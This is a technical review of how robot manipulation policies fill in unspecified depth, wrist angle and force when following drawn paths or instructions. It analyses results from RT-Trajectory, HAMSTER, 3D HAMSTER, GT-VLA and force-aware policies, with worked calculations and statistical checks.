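A policy can learn to rely on details that have nothing to do with the task, such as the camera position. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position, target object and instruction. When they paired the instruction from one set with the camera position from the other, the policy succeeded in only 20% of attempts and tended to do the task that matched the camera position. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both camera positions, success rose to 75% and the policy stopped making this error.

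Xing and colleagues also calculate how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera position, predicts the task when two datasets have nothing in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength is

4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one camera position, *C* is 0 and the camera predicts the task perfectly. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common camera positions, *C* is 4 and the strength falls to 0.5.

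The same thing could happen with an unspecified dimension. Suppose the 70 low demonstrations came from a lab with a camera on the left, and the 30 high ones from one with a camera on the right. A policy trained on both could learn to choose the height based on the camera position. A user who moved the camera would then get a different clearance from the same drawing and couldn't guess why.

### When the scene outweighs the user's input

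A strong prior can also override what the user did specify. The best evidence comes from policies that follow text. Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from LIBERO tasks, and π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, compared with 96.9% with instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports a smaller gap on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, where a policy that used only images scored 44.6% and one that also received instructions scored 47.8%.

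Fang and colleagues then tested new tasks in familiar scenes. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the original training task in 65.6%. When they removed the original object from the scene in one group of these tasks but kept the same instructions, average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%.

*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. If the scene almost determines the instruction, so that the instruction's remaining entropy *H*(*l* | *o*) is at most a small number ε, then the instruction can reduce the uncertainty about the action by at most ε. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore does almost as well in training as one that uses it, and training tends to find it because it is simpler.

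The calculation is more encouraging for a drawn path. The training path is a function of the motion, so knowing the motion leaves no uncertainty about the path. The path's information about the motion is therefore exactly *H*(*p* | *o*), the variety of paths that demonstrators took in that scene. Ignoring the line raises a policy's training loss a lot if demonstrators took many routes through the same kitchen, but hardly at all if each scene had only one route.

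Zhong and colleagues guard against this in GT-VLA by hiding the scene in some training images while leaving the line visible. Without this step, average success on unseen simulated tasks fell from 43.8% to 30.6%. In the full system, not following the line caused at most 8.3% of the failures in any group of tests. When the researchers removed the line and gave the policy only the target point, it sometimes repeated memorised motions even though the target was correct.

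Some systems take text as well as a path, so the prior can also influence the motion through the text. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies in which the instruction selects a familiar motion or location and vision only adapts it to the scene. If "put the cup on the shelf" selects a familiar motion in this way, the instruction may also determine the height, even though it doesn't mention it.

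Fang and colleagues propose a remedy for neglected instructions. They compute one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*<sub>without</sub> + ω(*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>)

where ω sets the strength. With a separately trained network for the second action, this raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the correct object by 15.5 percentage points. A similar method might make a policy follow a drawn path more closely, but it could not supply a missing height. If the policy clears the table by 5 cm both with and without the path, the difference is zero, and no value of ω will change it.

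### Values set by engineers

Some completions come from fixed rules rather than a learned prior. RT-Trajectory's drawing software interpolates between the heights a user enters. If those are 5 cm and 20 cm, linear interpolation gives 12.5 cm at the halfway point, regardless of what the demonstrators did. Taking a path's depth from the surface beneath it is also a fixed rule, as is 3DWay's requirement that the gripper always grasp from above. A controller may also have a fixed speed limit or closing force.

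Fixed rules can be just as wrong for the task as a learned prior, but an engineer can read them, predict their result in a new scene and change them. A single motion may combine rule-based and learned values, and a user watching the arm can't tell them apart. For example, the height may come from interpolation, the wrist angle from the demonstrations and the grip force from a controller setting.

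A classical motion planner also chooses among many possible motions, but it minimises a cost function written by an engineer. Suppose the cost of clearing the table by *h* centimetres is *h* + 100/*h*, where *h* stands for the extra travel and 100/*h* for the risk of hitting something. The cost is lowest at 10 cm, where it is 20, compared with 25 at both 5 cm and 20 cm. If the engineer changes the 100 to 400 to give collisions more weight, the planner will choose 20 cm. An engineer who wanted the same change from an imitation policy would have to find out which demonstrations produced the old height and then record or reweight others.

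This gives people something definite to argue about, though the planner's choice can still be wrong if the engineer left something out of the cost function.

### Learned completion against literal execution

Learned priors are hard to inspect, but the most direct evidence in their favour is RT-Trajectory's comparison with the planner that uses inverse kinematics to convert gripper poses directly into joint positions. The planner had no criterion for choosing between routes, but it still had to choose an elbow position, because a seven-jointed arm can usually hold the same gripper pose with its elbow in different places.

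| Task | Source of the poses | Inverse-kinematics planner | RT-Trajectory, 2D | RT-Trajectory, 2.5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | Video of a human hand | 42% | 94% | 100% |
| Folding a towel | Video of a human hand | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Picking up an object | Code from a language model | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Opening a drawer | Code from a language model | 71% | 60% | 60% |

The learned policy's advantage at picking shrinks from 52 percentage points to 6 when the poses come from code, probably because those poses contain fewer errors for the policy to correct. Gu and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the policy's ability to adjust to details such as the object's orientation.

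The planner's 11-point lead with the drawer could easily be due to chance if the number of trials was close to the 18 videos in the picking test. The towel results come from only four videos.

Besides its prior, the policy has the advantage of feedback. It receives new camera images as it moves and can try again after a failed grasp, whereas the planner carries out the poses it was given. Some of the gap at picking may therefore come from feedback. A planner that corrected its poses from the camera would be a fairer comparison, but Gu and colleagues didn't test one.

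### Copying and generalising

The success rates don't show whether RT-Trajectory replays training motions or produces new ones, so Gu and colleagues took each motion from their tests on unseen skills and searched the training set for the ten most similar.

Gu and colleagues measured similarity with the discrete Fréchet distance. If two people walk along two curves, joined by a leash, and each can pause but not turn back, the distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. They calculate it from the three-dimensional positions of the end-effector, so it takes height into account but ignores wrist angle and gripper actions. In the tabletop example, a motion that rises to 20 cm and one that never goes above 5 cm are at least 15 cm apart, even if they produce the same line on the image.

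The training data included closing the top drawer, and the training motions closest to that skill were mostly examples of it. For the unseen skills, the closest training motions came from different tasks and were generally less similar. Some were still surprisingly similar. For example, putting fruit into a tall bowl resembled certain recordings of moving one object near another.

The researchers also compared the height at which the gripper first closed or opened. For the unseen skills, this height often differed widely from the heights in the nearest training motions. In one rollout, the robot had to reach down to pick up a bottle, but the ten nearest training motions all showed it closing the middle drawer, which doesn't bring the gripper low enough. The policy went lower than any of them and picked up the bottle. In another rollout, the robot had to push a swivel chair, a motion that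 closely matched recordings of moving objects around a table. But the sketch had no mark for closing the gripper at first contact, and the policy correctly left it open.

So RT-Trajectory doesn't simply replay the nearest complete recording, as He and colleagues' cup-grasping policy did. But it outputs small movements, and the search compared whole motions, so the policy might still be joining parts of different recordings. For example, it could combine a descent from one task with a sideways movement from another to make a motion that looks new.

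The analysis also doesn't show where the new heights came from. Gu and colleagues don't separate the 2D policy, which had to infer height from the scene, from the 2.5D policy, which received it in the sketch. A 2.5D policy that reaches an unfamiliar height may only be following the sketch. For the 2D policy, the same motion would mean that it had inferred the height from the camera images.

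## Depth and height

When Gu and colleagues gave the 2D and 2.5D versions of RT-Trajectory the same line, the 2.5D policy lifted the object, but the 2D policy had to infer the height and pushed the object deeper into the scene. Pushing was a reasonable inference from the training data. Of the 542 tasks in the demonstrations, 337 involve moving one object near another, which the operators did at tabletop height. Only 17 consist simply of lifting an object, although some of the others also involve lifting. These are counts of tasks, not recordings, so the proportions in the data may differ, but the demonstrations probably still included far more examples of objects moving across a table than rising from it.

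### Where the height mattered

Gu and colleagues compared the two versions on seven skills that the training data didn't include, using human-drawn sketches.

| Task | Scenes | 2D policy | 2.5D policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing fruit in a container | 12 | 75% | 75% |
| Standing an object upright and moving it | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Moving an object within a drawer | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Restocking a drawer | 12 | 92% | 67% |
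| Picking an object from a chair | 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Folding a towel | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Swivelling a chair | 10 | 0% | 70% |
| Overall | 58 | 50% | 67% |

A caption in the paper gives the total as 64 trials, but the scene counts add up to 58. The success rates also fit 58 trials, since 50% for the 2D policy is 29 successes and 67% for the 2.5D policy is 39.

All ten extra successes come from the two tasks with a chair. On the other five tasks combined, each policy succeeded 29 times out of 40.

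During training, the robot had never picked anything up at the height of a chair seat. Gu and colleagues report that the 2D policy had difficulty inferring the right height for the grasp. They don't explain why it also failed every time at swivelling the chair. The cause may be the same, because the gripper has to meet the chair at the right point in space before it can push.

Specifying height made much less difference for familiar skills, where the two versions scored the same when language-model code generated the paths. The demonstrations included many examples of suitable heights for these tasks, so the 2D policy could rely on its prior for height, but they included no such examples for the chair.

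With so few scenes per task, luck could explain most of the individual gaps. If the two policies were equally good at swivelling a chair, a gap as large as 0 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 would occur about 0.3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts. The corresponding figures are 20% for picking from a chair and 32% for restocking a drawer, where the 2D policy did better. The drawer result therefore gives little reason to look for ways that knowing the height could do harm.

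The choice of sketches also favours the 2.5D policy, because the researchers tested them on a copy of that policy. A line that works only with its heights would pass this test, but the 2D policy would then receive the line without them. Someone drawing for the 2D policy might have found a different line that worked. The true advantage of specifying heights could therefore be smaller than 17 percentage points, although a better line seems unlikely to have made all 18 attempts with a chair succeed.

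### Paths that stick to surfaces

HAMSTER's low-level policies work on point clouds, so the flat path needs depths. The system gives each point the depth of the surface beneath it in the image. This rule, *surface lifting*, is correct when the gripper is touching the surface. When the gripper is in the air, the rule places the point too far from the camera.

Suppose a camera is 80 cm above a table, and the user wants the gripper to carry a cup 20 cm above the table at a horizontal distance of 60 cm from the camera. The camera ray through that position drops 60 cm over 60 cm of horizontal distance, so it reaches the table 20 cm farther away. Surface lifting puts the point there, 20 cm too low and 20 cm too far from the camera horizontally.

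In general, when the gripper is at height *h* and horizontal distance *x* from a camera at height *H*, the recovered point is *h* too low and *xh*/(*H* − *h*) too far away. At 2 cm above the table, the horizontal error in the example is only 1.5 cm. The lifted path is therefore nearly right at the two ends of a pick-and-place motion but badly wrong in between, where the arm carries the object. If the drawn line crosses a box in the image, the lifted path climbs the front of the box, runs along the top and drops to the table behind it.

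Hwang and colleagues call this the "graffiti effect". The name fits HAMSTER well because Li and colleagues draw the path on the camera image, whose pixels then become part of the policy's 3D scene. The line therefore appears on the surfaces of the table and the bowls. Hwang and colleagues say the policy then has trouble distinguishing the intended motion from the shape of the scene.

### Does a flat path help a 3D policy?

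To measure how much missing depth hurts performance, Hwang and colleagues trained three versions of the same low-level policy on the same demonstrations: one without a path, one with 2D paths from HAMSTER, and one with 3D paths from their own planner. The policy was 3D FlowMatch Actor, a successor to 3D Diffuser Actor that uses flow matching.

The simulated tests used 11 tasks from Colosseum, a benchmark that changes the lighting, textures, object sizes, camera position and other features of a scene. The researchers ran each task 25 times per condition. In tests on a real arm, they gave partial credit for each stage completed. Pouring and pick-and-place each had four equally weighted stages, and pressing a button had two.

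| Test | No path | 2D path | 3D path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unchanged scenes | 53.8% | 49.5% | 62.9% |
| Simulation, average over conditions | 36.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Simulation, all changes at once | 0.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Real arm, pressing buttons | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| Real arm, pouring | 50% | 45% | 68% |
| Real arm, pick-and-place | 30% | 46% | 62% |

The first row is too weak to support Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that 2D paths harm the policy in familiar scenes. Over 275 episodes, the percentages correspond to 148 successes without a path and 136 with a 2D path, a gap that chance would often produce. The 173 successes with 3D paths are much harder to explain by chance.

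The pouring result is similar. Each version made 25 attempts with four stages each, so the scores amount to 50 stages out of 100 with no path, 45 with a 2D path and 68 with a 3D path. The five-stage difference between no path and a 2D path means very little, but the 23-stage difference between 2D and 3D is probably real.

Pouring is also the task that surface lifting should harm most. The cup has to tilt in mid-air above the bowl, but a lifted path puts that point in the bowl or on the table behind it. Button pressing and pick-and-place should suffer less, because the button, the object before a grasp and the place where it will end up are all on surfaces. This fits the finding that 2D paths helped with buttons and pick-and-place but not with pouring.

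Depth may not fully explain why the 3D paths did better. The comparison holds the low-level policy fixed, but it changes the planner along with the path format. HAMSTER's planner receives only a colour image. 3D HAMSTER's planner builds on a newer VLM, also receives a depth map, and learned from about 4.4 million examples with depth, so it may be better at finding the right object. The 3D version led by 20 points even on pressing buttons, which depends little on mid-air heights, and this hints that the better planner helped. A cleaner test would delete the depths from 3D HAMSTER's own paths and lift the remaining 2D points to the surface, but Hwang and colleagues didn't run one.

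Li and colleagues, who also used Colosseum, had found a clear benefit from 2D paths with 3D Diffuser Actor as the policy. Averaged over all conditions, the success rate rose from 0.35 without a path to 0.46 with one, and in unchanged scenes it rose from 0.43 to 0.57. These gains were well above the variation across five random seeds. On five of the tasks, a policy with paths and half the demonstrations scored 0.36, while the policy without paths scored 0.18 with all of them.

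The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that 2D paths help on average, and the apparent harm in unchanged scenes could be due to chance. But the difference in gains, 11 points in one study and 2 in the other, still needs explaining.

Part of the explanation may be that a flat path helps the policy by showing which object to go to and where to take it, but surface lifting adds false heights. The net effect depends on how much the policy needed that help. The newer policy succeeded in 53.8% of unchanged scenes without any path, nearly as often as the older one did with a path, so it had less to gain from being shown the target.

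Hwang and colleagues' results fit this account. The 2D paths did not improve the success rate in familiar scenes, where the policy could find the target by itself. They raised it from 30.3% to 42.3% when the researchers changed the look of the table, and from 36.4% to 40.8% when the researchers added distracting objects. With the changed table, 2D paths did slightly better than 3D paths, which scored 39.6%. When all the changes were combined, both planners were probably failing to find the object, and it no longer mattered whether their paths included depth.

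How the path is given to the policy also affects how often it succeeds. Li and colleagues tested this on a real arm with RVT-2, which redraws the 3D scene from several virtual viewpoints before choosing an action. The arm completed 7 of 10 pick-and-place trials when the path was drawn over the camera image, and all 10 when the path was in separate image channels. From a new camera position, it completed 4 with the path drawn over the image and 9 with separate channels.

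Li and colleagues suggest that redrawing the scene from a new viewpoint breaks up a line painted on it, because the line crosses surfaces at different depths. The separate channels removed most of the failures without adding any depth information, so some of the trouble with a painted line comes from mixing it with the colours of the scene.

3D HAMSTER also avoids that mixing. It attaches a learned label to every point in the cloud to mark the point as path or scene, and it never discards path points when it thins the cloud to save computation. Hwang and colleagues didn't test these two measures separately from the depths, so the label and the retained path points may account for part of the improvement.

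### When the surface is the right answer

Surface lifting can be a reasonable rule. *WayTrace* (Patel, Frey et al., 2026) uses it to steer a robot with legs and wheels through a city. A VLM receives a short command such as "turn left at the intersection" and draws a ten-point path on the camera image. Software lifts the path into 3D space, and a separate policy drives the robot along it. On the longest real trip, the robot covered 1.37 km, and the operator intervened briefly twice.

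Here, the correct depth for each point on the planner's path is the depth of the ground. Many of the training paths came from sequences of street-level photographs. For each photograph, the researchers estimated the camera's position, moved 1.5 m straight down to find the ground beneath it, and projected those ground points into earlier images. Each point on these paths therefore marks a spot on the pavement. The robot also stays on the ground, so no part of its path is in mid-air, where the depth could be misjudged.

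The software takes the median depth in a 5-by-5-pixel window around each point, which reduces the effect of a single bad reading. If there is no reading, it extends the pixel's ray to the ground.

This can still fail because the planner sometimes draws the path straight through an obstacle, such as a pole or a parked bicycle, and the depth at that pixel is then the obstacle's. To catch this, the software fits a small plane to the surface around each point. It rejects the point if the surface is too uneven, slopes by more than 40 degrees, or is at a very different height from the ground along the path so far. It can bridge one or two rejected points if the path continues on the ground behind them. Otherwise, it ends the path before the obstacle.

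Patel and colleagues can write such a check because they know what a correct point looks like. For an arm, a similar rule would suit wiping a table or pushing a bowl across it. But when the arm is carrying a cup, a point on a flat, level tabletop would pass all these tests and still be 20 cm too low. The software would need information about which parts of the line involve contact. RT-Trajectory and HAMSTER mark where the gripper closes and opens, which identifies some contacts, but not a push with an open gripper.

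### Planners that choose the depth

A 3D planner outputs a depth for each point, so the system no longer has to take depths from surfaces. It depends instead on a neural network's estimate of where the gripper should be.

The planner in 3D HAMSTER uses measured depths as evidence for this estimate. One part of the network processes the colour image and another processes the depth map, and the combined result goes to a language model that writes the path as text. During training, the network also has to reconstruct the whole depth map. The total loss is

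*L* = *L*<sub>text</sub> + 0.1 *L*<sub>depth</sub>

where *L*<sub>text</sub> measures errors in the written path and *L*<sub>depth</sub> is the absolute difference between the true and reconstructed maps. A path has only a few depths in it, so without the second term the network would get little practice at preserving the geometry of the scene.

Hwang and colleagues tested the planner on 148 pick-and-place recordings not used in training. They counted a prediction as correct if its grasp and placement points were both within a set distance of those in the recording.

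| Planner | Input | Both within 5 cm | Both within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Colour image | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Colour image | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Colour image | 16.2% | 29.7% |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | Colour image | 39.2% | 60.1% |
| 3D HAMSTER, without the depth encoder | Colour image | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| 3D HAMSTER | Colour image and depth map | 41.9% | 65.5% |

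The first three are general-purpose models, and their makers have since released newer ones. RoboBrain 2.5 is an open robotics model that outputs paths in the same format as 3D HAMSTER, with an image position and a depth for each point. At the 5 cm threshold, RoboBrain was correct in 58 cases and 3D HAMSTER in 62, so their results were nearly equal even though RoboBrain had no depth map.

Adding the depth encoder raised 3D HAMSTER's score at 5 cm from 27.7% to 42.6%. Adding the reconstruction term then left it almost unchanged, at 41.9%. The term helped more with placement points, raising accuracy within 10 cm from 75.0% to 82.4%.

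Even the best planner therefore missed at least one end of the path by more than 5 cm in over half of the cases. The robot would not necessarily have failed that often, because some of the errors are sideways rather than in depth, and the robot can often put an object down 6 cm from where the original operator put it without harm. The low-level policy can also correct a path as it approaches an object. But an error of more than 5 cm at the grasp point is enough to miss a small object if the policy follows the path exactly.

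The test also scores only the grasp and the placement, where the gripper is close to a surface, so it is a weak check on the motion between them, where surface lifting is worst. A planner could score well and still carry the cup too low to clear an obstacle.

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole path when they evaluated RoboTracer, the model behind the flower-watering example. Their benchmark has 100 photographs of cluttered indoor scenes. A path succeeds only if it starts on the right object, ends in the right region of space and doesn't hit anything on the way. RoboTracer succeeded in 45% of cases when it received measured depth and the camera's properties, and in 39% with the colour image alone.

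Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general-purpose model, succeeded in 3% of cases. Its paths ended in the right part of the image in 33% of cases, but in the right part of 3D space in only 16%. In the researchers' examples, its paths look much like RoboTracer's in the image but float above their targets or run into objects.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of adding depth, keeping the training data and underlying model the same. A version that wrote a flat path and used a second model to predict the depths succeeded in 31% of cases. Replacing those predictions with what the researchers call oracle depth raised this to 34%. The version that wrote positions and depths together reached 39%. On a larger set of 800 cases, the results were 34%, 36% and 42%. Predicting depth as part of the path therefore seems to help modestly. Much of the difference between RoboTracer and the general-purpose models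 must come from other things, such as its training data.

Accurate depths are still hard to turn into accurate motion. When a real robot had to water flowers with the can 1–5 cm above each one, RoboTracer succeeded in 30% of attempts. MolmoAct succeeded in none, rising to 10% after additional training on successful runs. The researchers correct RoboTracer's points so that the arm can follow the path, then send them to a motion planner. The can's final height may therefore come partly from the VLM and partly from this correction.

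The main change for a user is that a 3D planner gives the depth as a number before the arm moves, so a system can display it. The height that RT-Trajectory's 2D policy chooses becomes visible only in the motion. But a 3D planner may not choose the height the user wanted. If the instruction is "put the cup on the shelf", the planner picks a height from patterns in its own training data, and that height may be as unsuitable as one from the policy's prior.

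These planners also start from an instruction rather than a line drawn by a person. 3D HAMSTER is trained partly to write a flat path and then add depths to it. In principle, it could use the same skill to add depths to a human drawing, but Hwang and colleagues don't report trying this. Their system also needs a depth camera and views the scene from one position, so an object that blocks the view can hide the depths it needs.

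### Training a policy to doubt the line

In GT-VLA, Zhong and colleagues keep the flat path but make the policy less dependent on it by deleting the line from some training images. Without this step, success on unfamiliar simulated tasks fell from 43.8% to 33.3%. Without the training on bent and shifted lines, it fell to 33.1%. It isn't clear how much of either benefit is related to depth. Most of the loss from always showing the line came from tasks with unfamiliar objects, where success fell from 41.8% to 21.4%. On tasks that test different goals, it fell only from 38.8% to 36.6%. Always showing the line may simply have made the policy less robust in general.

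Ambiguity between 2D and 3D causes roughly 20% of GT-VLA's failures, which is about 11% of all simulated attempts. The true share could be higher, because Zhong and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the planner draws a poor line and the policy then misjudges the depth, they count only the poor line. Inaccurate lines were the largest cause of failure in simulation, at 36.5%, and some of those failures could also involve depth errors.

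A policy trained this way has also learned to work without the drawn line, so it may depart from the line when a different motion seems to suit the scene. That helps if the line was misleading. But if the user drew an unusual route on purpose, perhaps to keep the gripper away from something fragile, the policy may treat the detour as an error and take the familiar route.

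## Orientation, force and timing

Even if a planner gives the correct depth for every point, the low-level policy still has to choose the wrist angle, the force and the speed. These choices affect each other. A gripper that holds a bottle by one end has to squeeze harder to stop it turning, and a faster lift also needs a firmer grip.

### One path, several grasps

If a user draws a line from a mug to a shelf, the gripper could come straight down and pinch the rim, or approach from the side and close on the handle. If the handle faces the camera, it covers part of the mug's body in the image, so a line that starts there fits a grasp on either the handle or the body.

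The policy may also ignore small differences in where the line starts. When Li and colleagues trained HAMSTER's low-level policies, they shifted the points of each path by random amounts, typically about 1% of the image, so that the policies would still work when a line was slightly wrong. In an image 640 pixels wide, that is about 6 pixels, or 1 cm on an object 1 m from the camera in the earlier example. If a user moves the start of the line by 1 cm to choose a different part of the mug, the change is no larger than this noise.

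When a robot hands someone a knife, the wrong wrist angle could injure them. If the gripper holds the knife where the blade meets the handle, turning the wrist 180° about a vertical axis switches between passing it handle first and blade first. The centre of the end-effector doesn't move when the wrist turns, so both motions produce the same drawn path.

A two-fingered gripper can lift a knife equally well at wrist angles of 0° and 180°, because it closes the same way after a half-turn. If operators used both angles equally often when putting knives in a drawer, a policy that samples its actions might hand someone the knife blade first half the time. A regression policy might average the two angles to 90°, and the fingers would close along the blade instead of across it.

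The user could ask the robot in words to hand over an object handle first, but HAMSTER sends those words to a planner that can output only image points and gripper actions. Li and colleagues removed the text instruction from RVT-2's input when they gave it a path. They kept a simplified instruction for 3D Diffuser Actor in the real-world tests to encourage it to follow the path. The wrist angle therefore comes mainly from the scene and the 320 demonstrations. The arm puts toy objects into bowls in 220 of these and knocks objects over or presses buttons in the rest, so none of the demonstrations includes handing an object to a person.

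Grasping researchers use the task to work out which part of an object the robot should hold. *GRIM* (2025) uses generated videos of a human hand as examples for the robot. Its descriptions of how to hold a cup include gripping the handle, cradling the warm body and pinching the rim of an empty teacup. *AffordGrasp* (2025) criticises earlier language-driven methods for grasping whole objects without considering which part the task needs.

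In *OVAL-Grasp* (Tong, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the parts of an object to grasp or avoid for a given task, and a VLM finds them in the image. The researchers tested 20 household objects with three tasks each. In cluttered scenes, the system selected the correct part 80% of the time. It outputs a heat map on the image, so something else must determine the angle of approach.

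The usual ways of scoring robot policies don't detect a grasp on the wrong part of an object. HAMSTER's pick-and-place score gives a quarter of a point each for reaching the object, picking it up, moving it to the container and placing it inside. A mug held by the rim would score the same as one held by the handle, so a high score is little evidence that the robot used the grasp the user wanted. *Imagine then Verify* (2026), by contrast, counts a grasp as successful only if the robot lifts the object stably and touches it on the part the task requires.

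The difference matters to people who receive objects from a robot. *LLM-Handover* (2025) describes a system that chooses its grasp based on what the person will do next with the object. In a user study, 88% preferred it to GraspGPT, an earlier method, for receiving a screwdriver. With the new system, nobody had to change their grip before using the screwdriver, whereas 36% did with GraspGPT. That 36% is probably five of 14 participants, because the regrasping rates are all multiples of one in 14.

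With a mug, the robot correctly turned the handle towards the person but held the mug upside down. People still preferred the new system, by 57% to 43%, but rated its understanding of the task slightly worse. Orientation has three angles, and the system got one of them right without constraining the other two.

Some tasks also require the wrist to turn during the motion. RT-Trajectory's test of standing an object upright and moving it needs such a turn, but neither version of the sketch shows it. Only 8 of the 542 training tasks involve placing an object upright. Both policies still succeeded in some scenes, so they could sometimes infer the turn from the scene and the line.

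A planner could instead output the wrist angle itself. In *H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model predicts the gripper's full position and orientation at the next important event, usually just after the gripper opens or closes, and a second model produces the movements that lead there. The predicted target would determine how the gripper holds a cup when it picks it up and when it puts it down, but the second model would still determine how far the cup tilts on the way. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the target doesn't fully determine the motion in between.

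### HAMSTER's failure breakdown

Li and colleagues sorted HAMSTER's failures on the real robot by whether the arm departed from the drawn path or followed it but failed to carry out the action. In their example of the latter, a wrong grasp angle lets the object slip.

| Low-level policy | Departed from the path | Failed in execution |
|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 10% | 90% |

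The shares add up to 100% for each policy, so they leave out failures caused by a badly drawn path, which the researchers describe separately.

The departures from the path in the first column include going to the wrong object as well as confusing "above" with "behind", so the two columns do not cleanly separate depth errors from errors in wrist angle. Some of RVT-2's departures may also come from the way it redraws the scene, which can break up the line, and adding depth might not fix those.

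Execution failures have equally mixed causes. The researchers don't report how many involved a wrong grasp angle. An object can also slip because the grip was too weak or the arm lifted too fast, and a video may not show which of these happened.

The percentages also depend on the order of events, because a rollout counts as an execution failure only if the arm first followed the path. Suppose two policies each fail to grasp in 20% of the rollouts in which they follow the path. If one departs from the path in 34% of its rollouts and the other in 2%, departures make up about 72% of the first policy's failures and about 10% of the second's. These are almost exactly HAMSTER's figures, even though the two policies grasp equally well.

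In the actual tests, the two policies had nearly the same average score at pick-and-place, 0.79 for RVT-2 and 0.78 for 3D Diffuser Actor. 3D Diffuser Actor therefore probably did have more execution failures on those tasks, but the cause could be angle, force, speed or a small error in position.

### A depth choice is also a force choice

HAMSTER's paths cannot communicate force, as Li and colleagues say, but the arm exerts some force whenever it touches something. Most of the policies discussed so far output positions or small movements, and a controller drives the motors towards them. Many controllers make the arm behave roughly like a spring. If a surface stops the gripper before it reaches its target, the arm presses with a force of

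*F* = *K*(*x*<sub>commanded</sub> − *x*<sub>actual</sub>)

where *K* is the stiffness of the arm in newtons per metre. The arm's willingness to give way is called *compliance*, and a lower *K* means more of it.

Suppose *K* is 500 N/m and the surface is rigid. A target 1 cm inside the surface produces a force of 500 × 0.01 = 5 N, about the weight of half a litre of water. A target 3 cm inside produces 15 N. The gripper stays at the surface in both cases, so the drawn path and nearly everything visible to a camera are the same.

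An error in depth therefore becomes an error in force. If the policy aims 5 cm too deep, the arm presses with 25 N, and if it aims 5 cm too high, the arm doesn't touch the surface at all. A stiffer arm makes this worse, since at 2,000 N/m a target only 1 cm inside the surface produces 20 N.

If the surface is soft, some of the distance goes into squashing it. For a surface with stiffness *k* and a target at depth *d* below its original position, the two springs share the distance, and the force is

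*F* = *d* × *Kk*/(*K* + *k*)

With *K* and *k* both 500 N/m, a target 1 cm below the surface produces 2.5 N, half the force it would produce on a rigid surface. The policy would have to know how soft the object is to choose the right depth.

Surface lifting, discussed earlier, gives the correct position for wiping a table but not the force. A controller that aims exactly at the surface doesn't press on it, so the cloth would only brush the table. To wipe properly, the policy has to aim below the path, and the path doesn't show how far.

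What a policy learns about force depends on whether its training data contain commanded or reached positions. When an operator presses a sponge against a board, the commanded position is inside the board, but the arm only reaches the surface. A policy trained on commanded positions can reproduce some of the force, as long as the board is in the same place. Reached positions leave out the extra depth that produced the force.

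Grip works in a similar way. Gu and colleagues detect a grasp from the gap between the commanded and measured finger positions. By the spring formula, the size of this gap also indicates how hard the gripper is squeezing, but RT-Trajectory's sketch records only when the gap appears. *Contact-Grounded Policy* (2026) makes more use of this relationship. It describes a policy for robot hands that predicts target positions for the controller, and the gap between the target and actual positions changes as the hand makes contact.

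### Policies that measure force

Recent experiments comparing policies with and without force information show how much a policy can miss when it has to infer force from images and positions. None of these experiments used a drawn path.

*Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations that people recorded with force-measuring handheld grippers to train a humanoid robot to push a heavy frame on wheels, turn a 12 kg box and wipe a whiteboard. The policy predicts a force for each hand as well as a motion. The controller shifts the hand's target into the surface and keeps adjusting the target until the measured force matches the prediction, so it doesn't need a measurement of how soft the surface is.

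This policy succeeded in 80% of rollouts, while a policy trained on the same demonstrations without force succeeded in 26.7%. Most of the benefit came from sending the predicted forces to the controller. The policy succeeded in 66.7% of rollouts with these force commands but no force readings, and in 36.7% with the readings but no commands.

The researchers also moved the whiteboard by up to 3 cm towards or away from the robot. The policy with force succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and the position-only policy in 3. With the 500 N/m arm in the example, a 3 cm shift would change the force by 15 N, enough to turn a light wipe into a hard push or break contact with the board.

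*In-the-Wild Compliant Manipulation with UMI-FT* (2026) also found that giving a policy force readings isn't enough. In one whiteboard test, a diffusion policy with these readings picked up the eraser but wiped incompletely or pressed too hard. Another policy received sound from a contact microphone and never succeeded, mostly because it used too much force. The researchers' method did better by also controlling the grip force and the arm's compliance.

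Images are a poor guide to force in wiping. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhaForce* that a camera rarely shows whether a tool has slightly lost contact or is pressing too hard. Their system plans movements six times a second and uses force measurements to correct them 24 times a second. Across five tasks on a real arm, it succeeded in 86% of attempts on average, 40 percentage points more than the policies they compared it with.

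Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the wiping time the force spent above 25 N or below 2.5 N. On a rigid surface, the 500 N/m arm would stay between these limits if its target were 0.5 to 5 cm below the surface. At 2,000 N/m, the target would have to be about 0.1 to 1.3 cm below it, which leaves less room for error in depth.

During wiping, PhaForce's correction is proportional to *F** − *F*, where *F* is the measured force and *F** is the desired one. The formula for training the correction takes *F** as given, so someone has to choose how hard the robot should wipe. An explicit force is easier to inspect and change than one implicit in demonstrations, but a value that suits a whiteboard could scratch a painted surface.

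A robot can sometimes find the right force by trial and error without measuring it. *FORCA* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes and revises programs for a robot arm. When the task is to wipe a line off a vase, a vision-only version improves by repeatedly adjusting the path's distance from the surface, which in effect tunes the force. This works when the vase stays still. The full system uses force measurements to correct the motion during contact, so it can respond when the vase moves.

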